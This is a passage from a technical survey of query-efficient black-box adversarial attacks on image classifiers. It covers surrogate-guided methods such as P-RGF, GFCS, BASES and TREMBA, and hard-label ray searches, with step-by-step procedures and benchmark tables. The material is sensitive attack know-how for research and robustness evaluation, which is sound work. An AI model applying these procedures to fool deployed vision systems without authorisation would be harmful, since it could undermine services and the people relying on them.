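| ResNet-50 | 673 (99.6%) | 265 (99.6%) | 429 (99.7%) | 232 (99.6%) |

In the coarse-grid versions, the attacker draws the random part of each probe on a 50×50 grid and enlarges it to cover the image. This reduces the number of dimensions to 7,500 and makes RGF considerably better even without a surrogate. The prior then saves only 29% to 46% of the queries. This fits the calculation above, since each random probe captures more of the gradient when there are fewer dimensions to search, so the prior replaces fewer probes.

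Cheng and colleagues also tried a simpler method, in which they ran ordinary RGF and then averaged its estimate with the surrogate's gradient, weighting each roughly in proportion to its expected cosine with the true gradient. This needed 735, 320 and 250 queries on the three targets, slightly fewer than P-RGF. The gain therefore seems to depend much more on weighting the surrogate's gradient properly than on whether the attacker adds it before or after probing.

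Surrogate gradients can also help in targeted attacks. *Diversity Can Be Transferred* (Tashiro, Song and Ermon, 2020) later tested this on ResNet-50, with ResNet-34 as the surrogate. Under an L2 budget, P-RGF used an average of 2,296 queries, 27% fewer than RGF's 3,141, compared with a 67% saving in untargeted attacks. Its success rate in targeted attacks was slightly lower, at 97.0% compared with 99.3%. Under an L-infinity budget, P-RGF succeeded in 65.3% of targeted attacks and RGF in only 25.0%.

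P-RGF also saved queries in a targeted test on CIFAR-10, where the calculation gives less reason to expect a saving. In *Boosting Black-Box Adversarial Attacks with Meta Learning*, Fu, Sun and Wang (2022) found that, against VGG13 with a limit of 600 queries, P-RGF needed 137 queries on average and RGF 271. P-RGF's success rate was slightly lower, at 82.0% compared with 85.1%. A cosine of 0.05 would be unlikely to save this many queries on such small images, so the prior was probably better aligned with the target's gradient. The study's other models included VGG16, a close relative of VGG13.

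### The Subspace Attack

P-RGF still uses random probes whenever the prior is not good enough to use alone. *Subspace Attack* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2019) instead takes every search direction from a surrogate.

They first tested how many dimensions a search needs by restricting Bandits, an existing surrogate-free attack, to random subspaces of CIFAR-10's 3,072-dimensional image space. Results barely improved beyond about 500 dimensions. They then built subspaces from the gradients of up to nine surrogates. These subspaces captured more of the target's true gradient than random ones did, and attacks within them failed less often.

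The full attack keeps a running estimate g of the target's gradient and repeats four steps:

1. Choose a surrogate at random and compute its gradient u at the current image.
2. Make two copies of g, one tilted slightly towards u and one slightly away from it. Move the image a short distance along each and send both results to the target.
3. Compare the two losses and adjust g along u in proportion to the difference.
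4. Take a PGD step using the signs of g, and clip the image to the perturbation budget.

Each round takes two queries. Because g carries over from round to round, the attacker keeps information from earlier queries, while P-RGF makes a new estimate at every step. Using one surrogate at a time also saves computation. When Yan and colleagues combined the gradients of all five surrogates in every round, the average number of queries fell only from 392 to 389.

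A few surrogates provide only a few gradient directions, which may all be far from the target's gradient. Yan and colleagues therefore used dropout, which switches off a random part of the surrogate before each gradient computation, so that one network yields many different gradients. They raised the dropped share from 5% to 50% during the attack.

Dropout helped most when the surrogates were poor. With surrogates trained on only 2,000 images, it reduced the failure rate against a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 from 9.6% to 0.3%, and the average number of queries from 519 to 392. With surrogates trained on the same 50,000 images as the target, it reduced the failure rate from 1.4% to 0.2% but raised the average number of queries from 59 to 111, because good surrogates make exploration less necessary.

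The natural baseline is Bandits-TD, which uses the same optimiser without surrogates. These are the untargeted results with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet, and a limit of 10,000 queries:

| Dataset and target | Bandits-TD, mean / median queries | Failures | Subspace Attack, mean / median queries | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | 713 / 266 | 1.2% | 392 / 60 | 0.3% |
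| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 887 / 222 | 4.2% | 462 / 96 | 1.1% |
| ImageNet, PNASNet | 1,437 / 552 | 12.1% | 680 / 160 | 4.2% |
| ImageNet, SENet | 1,055 / 300 | 6.4% | 456 / 66 | 1.9% |

These savings are more impressive because Yan and colleagues trained the surrogates on images that the targets had not seen (2,000 for CIFAR-10 and 75,000 for ImageNet), while most studies of this kind train them on the target's own data. The medians fell further than the means, so the surrogates helped most on typical images and less on the few that needed very long searches. In targeted attacks on three CIFAR-10 models, the mean fell by only 13% to 28%.

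### Output Diversified Sampling

Dropout produces new directions by changing the surrogate. Tashiro and colleagues left the surrogate intact and varied which of its outputs they tried to change. Their method, Output Diversified Sampling or ODS, gives each class a random weight between −1 and 1. If s(x) is the list of the surrogate's class scores and w the list of weights, the search direction is

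v = ∇( w · s(x) ) / ‖∇( w · s(x) )‖.

This is the direction that most quickly increases the weighted sum of the scores. One draw might raise the scores for "bus" and "teapot" while lowering the score for "tiger cat", and the next draw gives a different mixture.

Most random changes to an image's pixels barely alter a network's scores. Tashiro and colleagues tested this with VGG-19 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the target. They measured how far apart the target's outputs were for different perturbations, and the average distance was 0.79 with ODS and 0.07 with random noise. The difference disappeared when the surrogate was untrained. ODS also shrinks the search space, because every direction is a weighted sum of the gradients of the surrogate's class scores. An ImageNet surrogate with 1,000 classes therefore provides at most 1,000 independent directions at any one image, out of 150,528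 dimensions.

ODS can replace the random directions in many existing attacks. Tashiro and colleagues added it to RGF and to SimBA, which normally tries wave patterns from a fixed set. They used 300 ImageNet images with ResNet-50 as the target.

With four surrogates, ODS reduced SimBA's average in untargeted attacks from 909 queries to 242 and the median L2 perturbation from 2.95 to 1.40, and all the attacks succeeded. In targeted attacks, it reduced the average from 7,114 queries to 3,503 and raised the success rate from 97.0% to 98.3%. With one surrogate and an L2 budget, ODS reduced RGF's average from 633 queries to 133 in untargeted attacks and from 3,141 to 1,043 in targeted ones. The targeted success rate stayed at 99.3%, without the drop seen with P-RGF.

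The comparison with the Square Attack, which needs no surrogate, depends on the norm. Here, ODS-RGF had four surrogates.

| Budget | Goal | Square Attack, mean queries | ODS-RGF, mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | Untargeted | 647 (99.7%) | 144 (100%) |
| L2 | Targeted | 11,647 (96.7%) | 1,285 (99.0%) |
| L-infinity | Untargeted | 60 (100%) | 78 (100%) |
| L-infinity | Targeted | 2,317 (100%) | 1,242 (97.7%) |

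Surrogates made a large difference under the L2 budget, but the Square Attack was slightly better without them in untargeted L-infinity attacks. Tashiro and colleagues suggest that a good gradient estimate matters less under L-infinity because the attack uses only the signs of the gradient. Steering is also not always the best use of surrogates. In targeted L-infinity attacks, ODS-RGF needed about ten times as many queries as Suya and colleagues' later combination of a transfer attack and the Square Attack.

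### GFCS: the surrogate's gradient first

As a precaution, all these attacks mix the surrogate's gradient with random directions or add variety. Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022), in *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy*, argued that this caution was excessive because the surrogate's loss gradient usually works, and the attacker needs an alternative only when it fails.

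Their attack is called GFCS, for "Gradient First, Coimage Second". The coimage is the set of directions to which the surrogate's class scores respond at all, if one treats the network as linear near the current image. ODS draws its directions from this set. The attack works as follows:

1. Choose a surrogate at random and compute the gradient of its margin between the target's two highest-scoring classes.
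2. Move the image a fixed distance along this gradient, clip it to the budget and query the target. If the target's loss does not improve, try the opposite direction.
3. If either move helps, keep the new image and return to the first step with all the surrogates available again.
4. If neither helps, try the next surrogate. Once every surrogate has failed at the current image, try ODS directions until one of them helps, then return to the first step.

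The step length is the only setting to tune. The method doesn't require estimating a cosine or choosing λ, and it uses one or two queries per direction.

Lord and colleagues compared GFCS with earlier hybrids on 2,000 ImageNet images per target, using ResNet-152 as the surrogate and the same L2 budget and query limit as Cheng and colleagues. They reported medians because a few very long searches can dominate an average.

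| Attack | VGG-16, median queries | ResNet-50, median queries | Inception-v3, median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-RGF, original settings | 128 (99.95%) | 62 (100%) | 282 (99.25%) |
| P-RGF, new settings | 48 (99.90%) | 16 (99.95%) | 90 (99.00%) |
| ODS-RGF | 44 (99.95%) | 33 (100%) | 77 (99.95%) |
| SimBA-ODS, original step | 117 (99.45%) | 91.5 (99.65%) | 275 (95.10%) |
| SimBA-ODS, step ten times as long | 15 (99.65%) | 11 (99.90%) | 36 (98.50%) |
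| GFCS | 6 (99.90%) | 4 (99.85%) | 18 (98.60%) |

GFCS had the lowest median on all three targets in this table, but it failed more often than either RGF method on Inception-v3. LeBA, which also retrains its surrogate, came close, with medians of 8 on VGG-16 and 27 on Inception-v3.

The settings mattered almost as much as the choice of method. Making SimBA-ODS's steps ten times as long reduced its median query count on Inception-v3 from 275 to 36. When Lord and colleagues gave P-RGF the same settings as ODS-RGF, with ten probes per step, it improved greatly and needed half as many queries as ODS-RGF on ResNet-50. They concluded that most of ODS-RGF's apparent advantage came from its settings.

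That conclusion may be too strong. Tashiro and colleagues also list ten probes per step for their comparison, and ODS-RGF still needed fewer queries, averaging 133 against 211 for P-RGF. But they used a different surrogate and compared averages, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other. Small differences between published query counts are weak evidence of which method is better unless someone has tuned both.

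The ODS fallback was essential with only one surrogate. Without it, the attack succeeded on 58.55% of images for VGG-16, 75.90% for ResNet-50 and 38.25% for Inception-v3. With four surrogates, the loss gradients alone were enough for 98.65%, 96.50% and 80.20% of images, respectively. The complete attack with four surrogates succeeded on 99.40% of images for Inception-v3, with a median of 9 queries. Many images needed fewer than ten queries and little or no help from the fallback. On images that needed both parts of the attack, the fallback typically used about ten times as many queries as the loss gradients.

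Lord and colleagues tested whether a fixed list of good directions could work as well as computing a surrogate gradient at every step. They collected adversarial perturbations for a sample of images and extracted their principal components, the directions that best summarise them. SimBA did no better with these than with its usual wave patterns, and GFCS needed far fewer queries than SimBA with either set. The surrogate is therefore useful mainly because its gradient is specific to the current image.

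GFCS also considerably outperformed SimBA-ODS in targeted attacks with four surrogates. But all the networks in these tests were convolutional and had learned the same task from the same data. Lord and colleagues take the low query counts as evidence that such networks learn similar functions, and propose looking for networks that do not. Vision transformers are an obvious candidate, because images crafted on ResNet-50 rarely fooled one in Wang and colleagues' transfer tests.

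## Searching over surrogate weights and learned perturbations

GFCS and the other steered attacks use surrogates to choose directions, but they still change the image itself at every step. An attacker can instead search over a short list of numbers that control how the surrogates produce the perturbation. Write the perturbation as

d = G(x, u),

where x is the seed, G is a procedure built from the surrogates and u is the short list. The attacker adjusts u, G turns it into a full-size perturbation, and the target's answer shows whether the adjustment helped. For an ImageNet image with about 150,000 colour values, u can have as few as 20 entries.

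This works well if most of the perturbations that G can produce fool classifiers in general, because a few queries are then enough to find one that fools the target. But the search cannot find a perturbation that G cannot produce, no matter how many queries it uses.

### BASES: one weight per surrogate

The simplest version comes from Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*. In their attack, BASES, the short list contains one weight for each surrogate. A transfer attack on several surrogates usually counts them all equally, as the Hybrid Batch Attack does when it adds up their losses. BASES looks for the perturbation that minimises a weighted sum:

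w_1·L_1(x + d) + w_2·L_2(x + d) + … + w_N·L_N(x + d), with ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

Here L_i is low when surrogate i gives the label the attacker wants, and the weights are never negative and add up to 1. For any fixed weights, this is an ordinary white-box problem that PGD can solve without queries. Most choices of weights give an image that fools all the surrogates, so the surrogates alone cannot show which choice is best. The attacker uses the target to decide:

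1. Give every surrogate the weight 1/N, run PGD and send the image to the target. This first query is a plain transfer attack.
2. If it fails, pick one surrogate and make two new sets of weights, one with that surrogate's weight slightly raised and one with it slightly lowered. Rescale each set so that it adds up to 1.
3. Run PGD once with each set and send both images to the target.
4. Keep the set that gave the lower loss on the target, and repeat with the next surrogate until an image succeeds or the queries run out.

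The loss on the target is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the wanted class, so a negative value means success. Suppose the attacker has three surrogates, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and the very small network SqueezeNet, and changes the weight of ResNet-18 by a tenth. One round might look like this, with illustrative losses:

| Weights | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | SqueezeNet | Loss on the target |
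|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2.0 |
| ResNet-18 raised | 0.323 | 0.355 | 0.323 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-18 lowered | 0.345 | 0.310 | 0.345 | 2.3 |

The attacker keeps the second row and adjusts SqueezeNet next. Because the three weights add up to 1, every mixture is a point in a triangle with one surrogate at each corner. The search starts at the centre. Cai and colleagues mapped the loss of several targets over this triangle. An arbitrary mixture often failed, so the attacker had to move to another part of the triangle.

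The main tests used 1,000 ImageNet-like images, targeted attacks, an L-infinity budget of 16/255 and 20 surrogate models from different families. BASES could make up to 50 queries per image, and the other attacks could make up to 500. The table gives the average number of queries, with success rates in brackets. TREMBA, an earlier attack, searches over the latent code of a trained generator.

| Attack | Numbers searched | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | ResNeXt-50 |
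|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODS | 1,000 | 261 (49.0%) | 266 (49.7%) | 270 (42.7%) |
| GFCS | 1,000 | 101 (89.1%) | 76 (95.2%) | 86 (92.9%) |
| TREMBA | 1,568 | 92 (89.2%) | 70 (90.5%) | 100 (85.1%) |
| BASES | 20 | 3.0 (95.9%) | 1.8 (99.4%) | 1.8 (99.7%) |

Much of this success comes from the transfer attack on 20 surrogates. On DenseNet-121, the first image, made with equal weights, succeeded 75.5% of the time. To see what the weight search added, Cai and colleagues ran the Square Attack on the first images that had failed. It succeeded on 33.9% of them within 500 queries, at an average of 238 queries, while BASES succeeded on nearly all of them. If BASES's average counts only successful attacks, it took about four queries for each of these images, including the first query. Both attacks had the same surrogates and the same first image, so the difference is good evidence that searching over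 weights is much more efficient than searching over pixels.

The ensemble also contained close relatives of all three targets: VGG-13 and VGG-16, two other DenseNets, and ResNeXt-101. The attack would probably work less well against an architecture unlike any in the ensemble.

BASES also uses fewer queries by doing more computation locally. Each query requires a new white-box attack on the whole ensemble, which took about 18 seconds with 20 surrogates and 2.4 seconds with four on an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. The extra computation is usually worthwhile when each query costs the attacker money or risks detection.

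Since the method needs only a loss from each model, it also works for tasks other than classification. With two surrogates, Cai and colleagues made the object detector RetinaNet miss stop signs in 27% of images on the first query and in 81% within 50 queries.

### TREMBA: searching a generator's code

Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding*, trained a network to produce the perturbations. Their generator has two halves. An encoder E compresses the seed into a code z, which has 1,568 numbers for an ImageNet image, and a decoder D expands the code into a perturbation:

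z = E(x), d = ε · tanh(D(z)).

The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so every code gives a perturbation within the L-infinity budget.

Training uses only the surrogates. The attacker runs many images through the generator, adds the resulting perturbations and adjusts the generator to lower the loss

max( max over i ≠ t of s_i(x + d) − s_t(x + d), −κ ),

where t is the class the attacker wants and s_i is the surrogates' raw score for class i. The loss stops falling once class t leads by κ. Huang and Zhang set κ to 200, so training goes on long after the surrogates give the wrong label, which makes the perturbations more likely to transfer.

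The query search then starts from the code of the seed. In each round, the attacker draws 20 random codes z_k near the current code z, decodes them, sends the 20 images to the target and computes

g ≈ (1/20) · Σ L_k · (z_k − z) / σ²,

where L_k is the target's loss on image k and σ is the typical distance of the random codes from z. The attacker moves z a step against g and repeats. This is the NES method from the Hybrid Batch Attack, but it estimates a gradient for 1,568 numbers instead of about 150,000.

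In the main ImageNet test, the attacker tried to make the target model output the label "tench", a kind of fish, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and up to 50,000 queries. All the surrogate-based attacks used the same four surrogate models.

| Attack | VGG-19 | ResNet-34 | DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES from the seed | 12,283 (94.9%) | 14,418 (93.9%) | 12,538 (95.7%) | 10,276 (97.8%) |
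| NES from a transfer candidate | 6,854 (96.3%) | 8,737 (96.0%) | 8,627 (96.6%) | 9,375 (98.0%) |
| P-RGF from a transfer candidate | 2,262 (98.1%) | 6,309 (93.6%) | 7,263 (94.7%) | 10,048 (91.6%) |
| TREMBA | 853 (98.5%) | 1,206 (96.4%) | 1,124 (98.5%) | 1,210 (99.2%) |

If an attack succeeded on fewer images than the most successful attack, Huang and Zhang counted the full 50,000 queries for each image in the shortfall when computing these averages. Those images account for about 3,800 of P-RGF's average of 10,048 queries on MobileNetV2. Without them, P-RGF would average about 6,750, still more than five times as many as TREMBA.

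Searching a small code does not by itself make an attack effective. One version of AutoZOOM also searches the code of an encoder and decoder, but they are trained only to reproduce ordinary images, without a surrogate. It succeeded on 26% to 32% of images in the tench test. In untargeted attacks on VGG-19, shrinking its code to 512 numbers lowered its success rate from 94.2% to 64.4%. TREMBA's advantage therefore depends on what its decoder has learned to produce. Its perturbations for "tench" contain patterns like fish scales, and those for bird classes contain patterns like feathers. Huang and Zhang argue that such patterns transfer well because different classifiers rely on the same features.

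However, training TREMBA takes a lot of computation. A targeted attack needs a separate generator for every class the attacker might want, and each generator took 500 passes through its training images (49,000 for ImageNet). Cai and colleagues could therefore test TREMBA on only six target classes. BASES accepts any target class without further training.

### CG-Attack: refitting part of a learned distribution

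TREMBA's decoder stays the same throughout the attack, even if the target differs from the surrogates. *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution* (2020) introduced CG-Attack, which lets the attacker correct part of what it learned from the surrogates. CG-Attack models the distribution of perturbations with c-Glow, an invertible network that turns simple random noise into samples from a much more complicated distribution. The attacker takes only some of c-Glow's parameters from the surrogates and fits the rest with queries to the target, because transferring all of them would also carry over any bias from the differences between the surrogates and the target.

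A recent re-run of CG-Attack suggests that this correction has limits when queries are scarce. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* allowed the attack 100 queries per image. The attack succeeded on 44% of images for ResNet-50, with an average of 18 queries per success, but on only 22% for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, and 13% to 20% for two transformers and two state-space models, a still newer type of network. MCGAttack, a successor that trains on many surrogate tasks so that it can adapt quickly, succeeded on 83% of images for ResNet-50 with about four queries, but on only 21% to 49% for the newer networks. One hundred queries leave little room for refitting, so these results mostly reflect how well the learned starting point suits each architecture.

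### Score-based search inside a diffusion model

A general image generator can also define the search space, with no surrogate classifier involved. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, used Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that creates images by removing noise from a compressed code in small steps. Their attack uses queries but no surrogate, so it is a score-based attack, not a hybrid. It works as follows:

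1. Encode the seed and run the last five denoising steps backwards, which gives a partly noisy code.
2. Run a score-based attack on this code. Decode each candidate into an image, query the target, and keep every number in the code within 0.1 of its starting value.
3. Remove some noise with one ordinary denoising step, then attack the new code in the same way.
4. Continue until no noise is left, and decode the result.

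The attack runs six times per image with a limit of 60 queries per run, for a total of at most 360. Chen and colleagues also tested two ways of guiding the denoising. Runner-up guidance pushes each step towards the wrong class that the target currently scores highest. Prompt search uses extra queries to find a small change to the text description that makes the target more likely to err.

Because the final image has no norm budget, image quality needs separate measures. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of a set of images with those of a reference set. LPIPS compares each altered image with its original, using the internal features of a neural network. Lower scores are better for both. The table shows averages over eleven undefended targets for the strongest search method and two of the transfer attacks in the comparison.

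| Attack | Maximum queries | Target's accuracy | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 89.4% | 57.8 | – |
| DiffAttack (transfer) | 0 | 39.4% | 65.4 | 0.143 |
| APA-GC (transfer) | 0 | 17.7% | 72.0 | 0.220 |
| Diffusion search | 360 | 21.3% | 59.4 | 0.108 |
| Diffusion search | 720 | 12.1% | 59.6 | 0.107 |
| With strong runner-up guidance | 365 | 11.7% | 67.5 | 0.164 |
| With prompt search | 665 | 15.4% | 60.1 | 0.111 |

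With 720 queries, the search fooled the targets more often than the best transfer attack and changed the images less. Runner-up guidance achieved about the same accuracy with half the queries, but it added visible traces of the wrong class and lost most of the gain in FID. Prompt search preserved image quality, but the plain search worked better with a similar number of queries. For some weaker search methods, prompt search worked better.

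However, these images are not close to the originals by the usual standards. The average pixel error that Chen and colleagues report corresponds to a typical change of about 17 on the 0–255 scale, which is more than BASES could change any value in its tests. Some of the error probably comes from encoding and rebuilding the image, since even their weakest attack had a typical change of about 15. Success rates from this attack therefore can't be compared with those from attacks with an L-infinity budget.

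Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with a toy problem in two dimensions. Three overlapping clouds of points stand for three classes, the target is a small neural network, and the surrogate is a linear classifier, which can only draw straight boundaries. They attacked 100 points in four ways:

| Method | Target fooled |
|---|---|
| Transfer: follow the surrogate's gradient | 29% |
| Queries only: eight per step | 10% |
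| Queries and prompt search | 49% |
| Queries and runner-up guidance | 100% |

The transfer attack tended to cross the surrogate's decision boundary without reaching the target's. In the query attack, each denoising step pulled the point back towards its original class and undid most of the progress. Guidance changed the direction of the denoising, so the denoising and the attack no longer counteracted each other.

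The toy problem illustrates the mechanism well but exaggerates its importance. On real images with ResNet-50 as the target, accuracy was 85.2% under runner-up guidance without the query search, 20.8% under the query search alone, and 14.2% under both together. In the toy problem, nobody can judge by eye whether a point still belongs to its original class, and guidance that pushes it far enough into another cloud may make it a genuine member of the other class. None of the four methods combines queries with a surrogate, so the comparison does not test hybrid attacks.

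### When the search space contains no solution

A search over a few numbers fails if none of the perturbations it can produce fools the target. For BASES, this happens when no mixture of surrogates resembles the target closely enough. Cai and colleagues tested ensembles of 4, 10 and 20 surrogates, and the attack was much weaker with four on every target they tried. Success rates barely changed when they replaced the query search with the exact gradient of the target's loss with respect to the weights, which only a white-box attacker could compute. With a small ensemble, the main problem seems to be a shortage of useful mixtures, so a better search would not help much.

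The choice of surrogates matters as well as their number. In one experiment, Cai and colleagues ran BASES against VGG-19, saved the images from each round and sent them in order to six other models. Almost all the attacks succeeded against five of them, but the success rate against the sixth, the large vision transformer ViT-L-16, rose from 18% on the first query to only 63%. Nineteen of the 20 surrogates were convolutional networks. A different mixture of the same surrogates might have worked better, because the search chose the weights using VGG-19's scores. With ViT-L-16's own scores, it might have put more weight on the one transformer in the ensemble.

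A learned space can also leave out some adversarial perturbations. On a simple MNIST network, NES searched the pixels directly and succeeded on 99.98% of images, while TREMBA succeeded on 99.75% with fewer than half the queries. Some images evidently had adversarial versions within the budget that TREMBA did not find. The gap is tiny here, but Huang and Zhang warn that generators are more limited against robust models. An attacker could switch to a pixel search when the search of the learned space stalls, much as GFCS falls back on ODS, but would need the usual number of queries for the remaining images.

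In most of these tests, the attacker's surrogates had also been trained on the same data and classes as the target. The main exception is the test on Google's commercial image-labelling service, whose training data and full list of labels were unknown. Cai and colleagues reported a 91% success rate on 100 images, with an average of 2.9 queries. But they counted any change in the top label as a success, and an image may have several correct labels. In a similar test, Huang and Zhang noted that one of the attacks they compared had changed the labels of a shark photograph without making them clearly wrong.

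### Giving every attack the same surrogates

The paper introducing each of these methods includes a table in which the method beats older attacks. The method may be better, or its attacker may only have had more resources. Suya and colleagues demonstrated the difference using Tashiro and colleagues' results for targeted attacks with an L-infinity budget.

The original comparison gave ODS-RGF four surrogates and the Square Attack none, so it could not show whether ODS-RGF needed fewer queries because of its search method or its surrogates. When Suya and colleagues used the same surrogates to try a transfer attack before running the older Square Attack, the combination needed less than a tenth as many queries as ODS-RGF.

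The Hybrid Batch Attack had already used this combination before ODS-RGF appeared. In this setting, most of the surrogates' value came from the most obvious way of using them.

The re-run refutes the claim that ODS-RGF was the best use of four surrogates in this setting, but it does not show that ODS directions are useless. Suya and colleagues did not give ODS-RGF the same transfer attack as a first step, so the comparison still doesn't isolate the search method. They also tested only one norm, and the Square Attack had been much further behind under an L2 budget.

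Cai and colleagues gave GFCS the same 20 surrogates as BASES. They also found that BASES outperformed a transfer attack followed by the Square Attack, a baseline that ODS-RGF had failed to beat. The 500-query limit was tight for the Square Attack, though, and a higher limit would probably have narrowed the gap in success rates. Their comparison with TREMBA is weaker because TREMBA's generator was trained on only four surrogates. When BASES also had four, it was still ahead for the first few queries, but TREMBA could reach a higher success rate with more queries.

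The diffusion results have the opposite imbalance because Chen and colleagues' attack could send hundreds of queries to each target, while the transfer attacks could send none. Feedback from the target unsurprisingly helps. A more informative baseline would start a query search from the best transfer attack's images and allow it the same 720 queries.

Suya and colleagues recommend comparing attacks only when the attackers have the same access to the target, receive the same kind of answer, and hold the same pretrained models and similar data. If a new attack needs something extra, researchers should also give it to the older attacks and adapt them to use it. They also recommend reporting local running time, which matters for BASES because two attacks may both need three queries, but one may run 20 networks for a minute to prepare them.

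## Using surrogates when the model returns only a label

Attackers can still use a warm start when the target returns only labels, because one label shows whether a transfer candidate has worked. Steering the search is harder, because P-RGF sets the weight of the surrogate's gradient by measuring how fast the target's loss changes along it, and labels don't provide that measurement. A steered attack therefore needs another quantity that changes gradually and that the attacker can work out from labels alone.

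### Distance along a ray

The distance from the seed to the nearest mistake in a given direction is such a quantity. From the seed x, the attacker moves in a straight line along a direction θ until the target gets the label wrong. The distance covered is

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which f( x + λ · θ/‖θ‖ ) ≠ y.

In a targeted attack, the condition is that the target returns the label t. If no point on the ray meets the condition, g is infinite. The attacker looks for the direction with the smallest g, because the point where that ray crosses the boundary is the adversarial image closest to the seed. Decision boundaries are mostly smooth, so turning the ray slightly usually changes g only slightly. The attacker can therefore minimise g step by step, even though the labels themselves don't change gradually.

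The attacker measures g with a binary search. The search starts with the seed, which the target labels correctly, and a point further along the ray that it mislabels. The attacker queries the midpoint, keeps the half of the interval in which the label changes, and repeats. If the two points start 40 apart and the attacker wants g to within 0.0001, this takes 19 queries. OPT, a 2019 attack that introduced this approach, estimated the gradient of g by measuring the distance again for each random direction it tried. At 19 queries per measurement, an estimate from 200 directions would take 3,800 queries.

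Its successor, Sign-OPT (2020), finds out only whether the distance rises or falls, which takes a single query. Suppose g(θ) is 12, and the attacker tilts the ray slightly towards a random direction u. The attacker then queries the image at distance 12 on the tilted ray. If the target labels it correctly, the boundary is now further away than 12, and the sign is +1. If the target gets it wrong, the boundary is nearer, and the sign is −1. After testing q directions, Sign-OPT adds them up as

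v = sign_1 · u_1 + sign_2 · u_2 + … + sign_q · u_q

and turns the ray away from v. The price is a rougher estimate, since a direction that changes the distance a lot counts no more than one that barely changes it.

### Setting the prior's weight by hand

The first label-only attacks to use a surrogate were based on walks along the decision boundary rather than on rays. The Biased Boundary Attack (2019) follows the Boundary Attack's random walk but tilts each sideways move towards the surrogate's gradient. It first removes the part of that gradient that points towards or away from the seed, so the move stays sideways. A fixed setting controls the tilt, and the attack's inventors recommend 0.3. At 1, the sideways move is a PGD step on the surrogate.

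Park, Miller and McLaughlin (2024), in *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, introduced SQBA, which uses the surrogate first and random directions later. It perturbs the seed along the surrogate's gradient and then uses a binary search to bring the image back to the target's decision boundary. At each step, it computes several surrogate gradients at points between the seed and the surrogate's own adversarial image. It follows the one that brings the image closest to the seed while the target still gets the label wrong. When these steps become very short, SQBA switches to the method of HopSkipJump, a surrogate-free attack that estimates the boundary's orientation from the labels of random points nearby. Park and colleagues write the combined direction as

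β · (surrogate direction) + (1 − β) · (estimated direction),

but β is only ever 1 or 0, so the attack never mixes the two.

They tested untargeted attacks on undefended ImageNet networks, limiting the L2 norm of the perturbation to 10% of the norm of the image itself. These are the success rates on VGG-16, with ResNet-18 as the surrogate where the attack uses one:

| Attack | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
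|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 2.2% | 40.8% |
| Sign-OPT | 11.4% | 15.7% |
| Biased Boundary Attack | 6.3% | 40.6% |
| SQBA | 65.5% | 80.9% |

However, the Biased Boundary Attack began from random noise in this test, while SQBA began from an image crafted on the surrogate. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) later gave both attacks the same PGD starting image in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ResNet-101 as the target. At 1,000 queries, this raised the Biased Boundary Attack's success rate from 47.6% to 89.8%, slightly above SQBA's 88.5%, so most of SQBA's early lead seems to come from its starting image. After 10,000 queries, SQBA did better, with an average distortion of 2.96 compared with 4.03 for the Biased Boundary Attack.

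Ma and colleagues object that both attacks, and CISA (Customized Iteration and Sampling Attack, 2023), set the prior's weight by trial and error instead of calculating it. If the surrogate's gradient points well away from the target's, a fixed weight gives it too much influence. SQBA partly avoids this by dropping the surrogate when it stops helping. However, a partly correct prior is still worth combining with random directions, which SQBA cannot do because it only switches the prior's weight between 0 and 1.

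### A surrogate gradient for the distance

Their own attacks, Prior-Sign-OPT and Prior-OPT, add surrogates to the ray search. The ideal prior would be the gradient of g on the surrogate, which shows how to turn the ray so that it reaches the surrogate's boundary sooner. But g is the result of a binary search, so the attacker cannot differentiate it directly. Ma and colleagues use the surrogate's margin at a point on the ray instead:

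h(θ, λ) = s_y − max over i ≠ y of s_i, at the image x + λ · θ/‖θ‖,

where s_i is the surrogate's score for class i. The margin is zero at the surrogate's decision boundary. Let λ_0 be the distance to that boundary along the current ray. If the attacker turns the ray and the margin at distance λ_0 becomes positive, the surrogate now labels that point correctly, so the boundary has moved outwards. A rise in h at a fixed distance therefore means a rise in g.

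The implicit function theorem makes this exact. Since h is zero wherever λ equals g(θ),

∇g(θ) = − ∇h(θ, λ_0) / (∂h/∂λ),

where ∇h is the gradient with respect to θ while λ_0 stays fixed. The margin falls as the ray crosses the boundary, so ∂h/∂λ is negative and the two gradients point the same way. The attacker can compute ∇h by ordinary backpropagation. The binary search for λ_0 also runs on the surrogate, so the prior costs no queries to the target.

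### Signs for random directions, slopes for priors

The attacker now has s priors, one per surrogate, and adds random directions to bring the total to q. Priors from similar surrogates overlap, so adding them directly would count the shared part more than once. Gram–Schmidt orthonormalisation prevents this by taking the directions in order, priors first, subtracting from each its components along the earlier ones, and scaling the remainder to length 1.

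The best estimate these directions can give is the projection of the true gradient onto their span. To calculate it, the attacker would multiply each direction by the slope of g along it and add up the results. But measuring each slope takes a binary search, and doing this for all q directions would take too many queries.

Prior-Sign-OPT replaces every slope with its sign. This takes no more queries than Sign-OPT, but it gives a prior no more weight than any random direction. Even if the prior were identical to the true gradient, combining it with 49 random directions would give an estimate whose cosine with that gradient is only 1/√50, or 0.14.

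Prior-OPT treats the two kinds of direction differently. Random directions all have roughly the same small cosine with the gradient, so their signs are enough. Priors can be very good or nearly useless, so their slopes are worth measuring. Each step of the attack works as follows:

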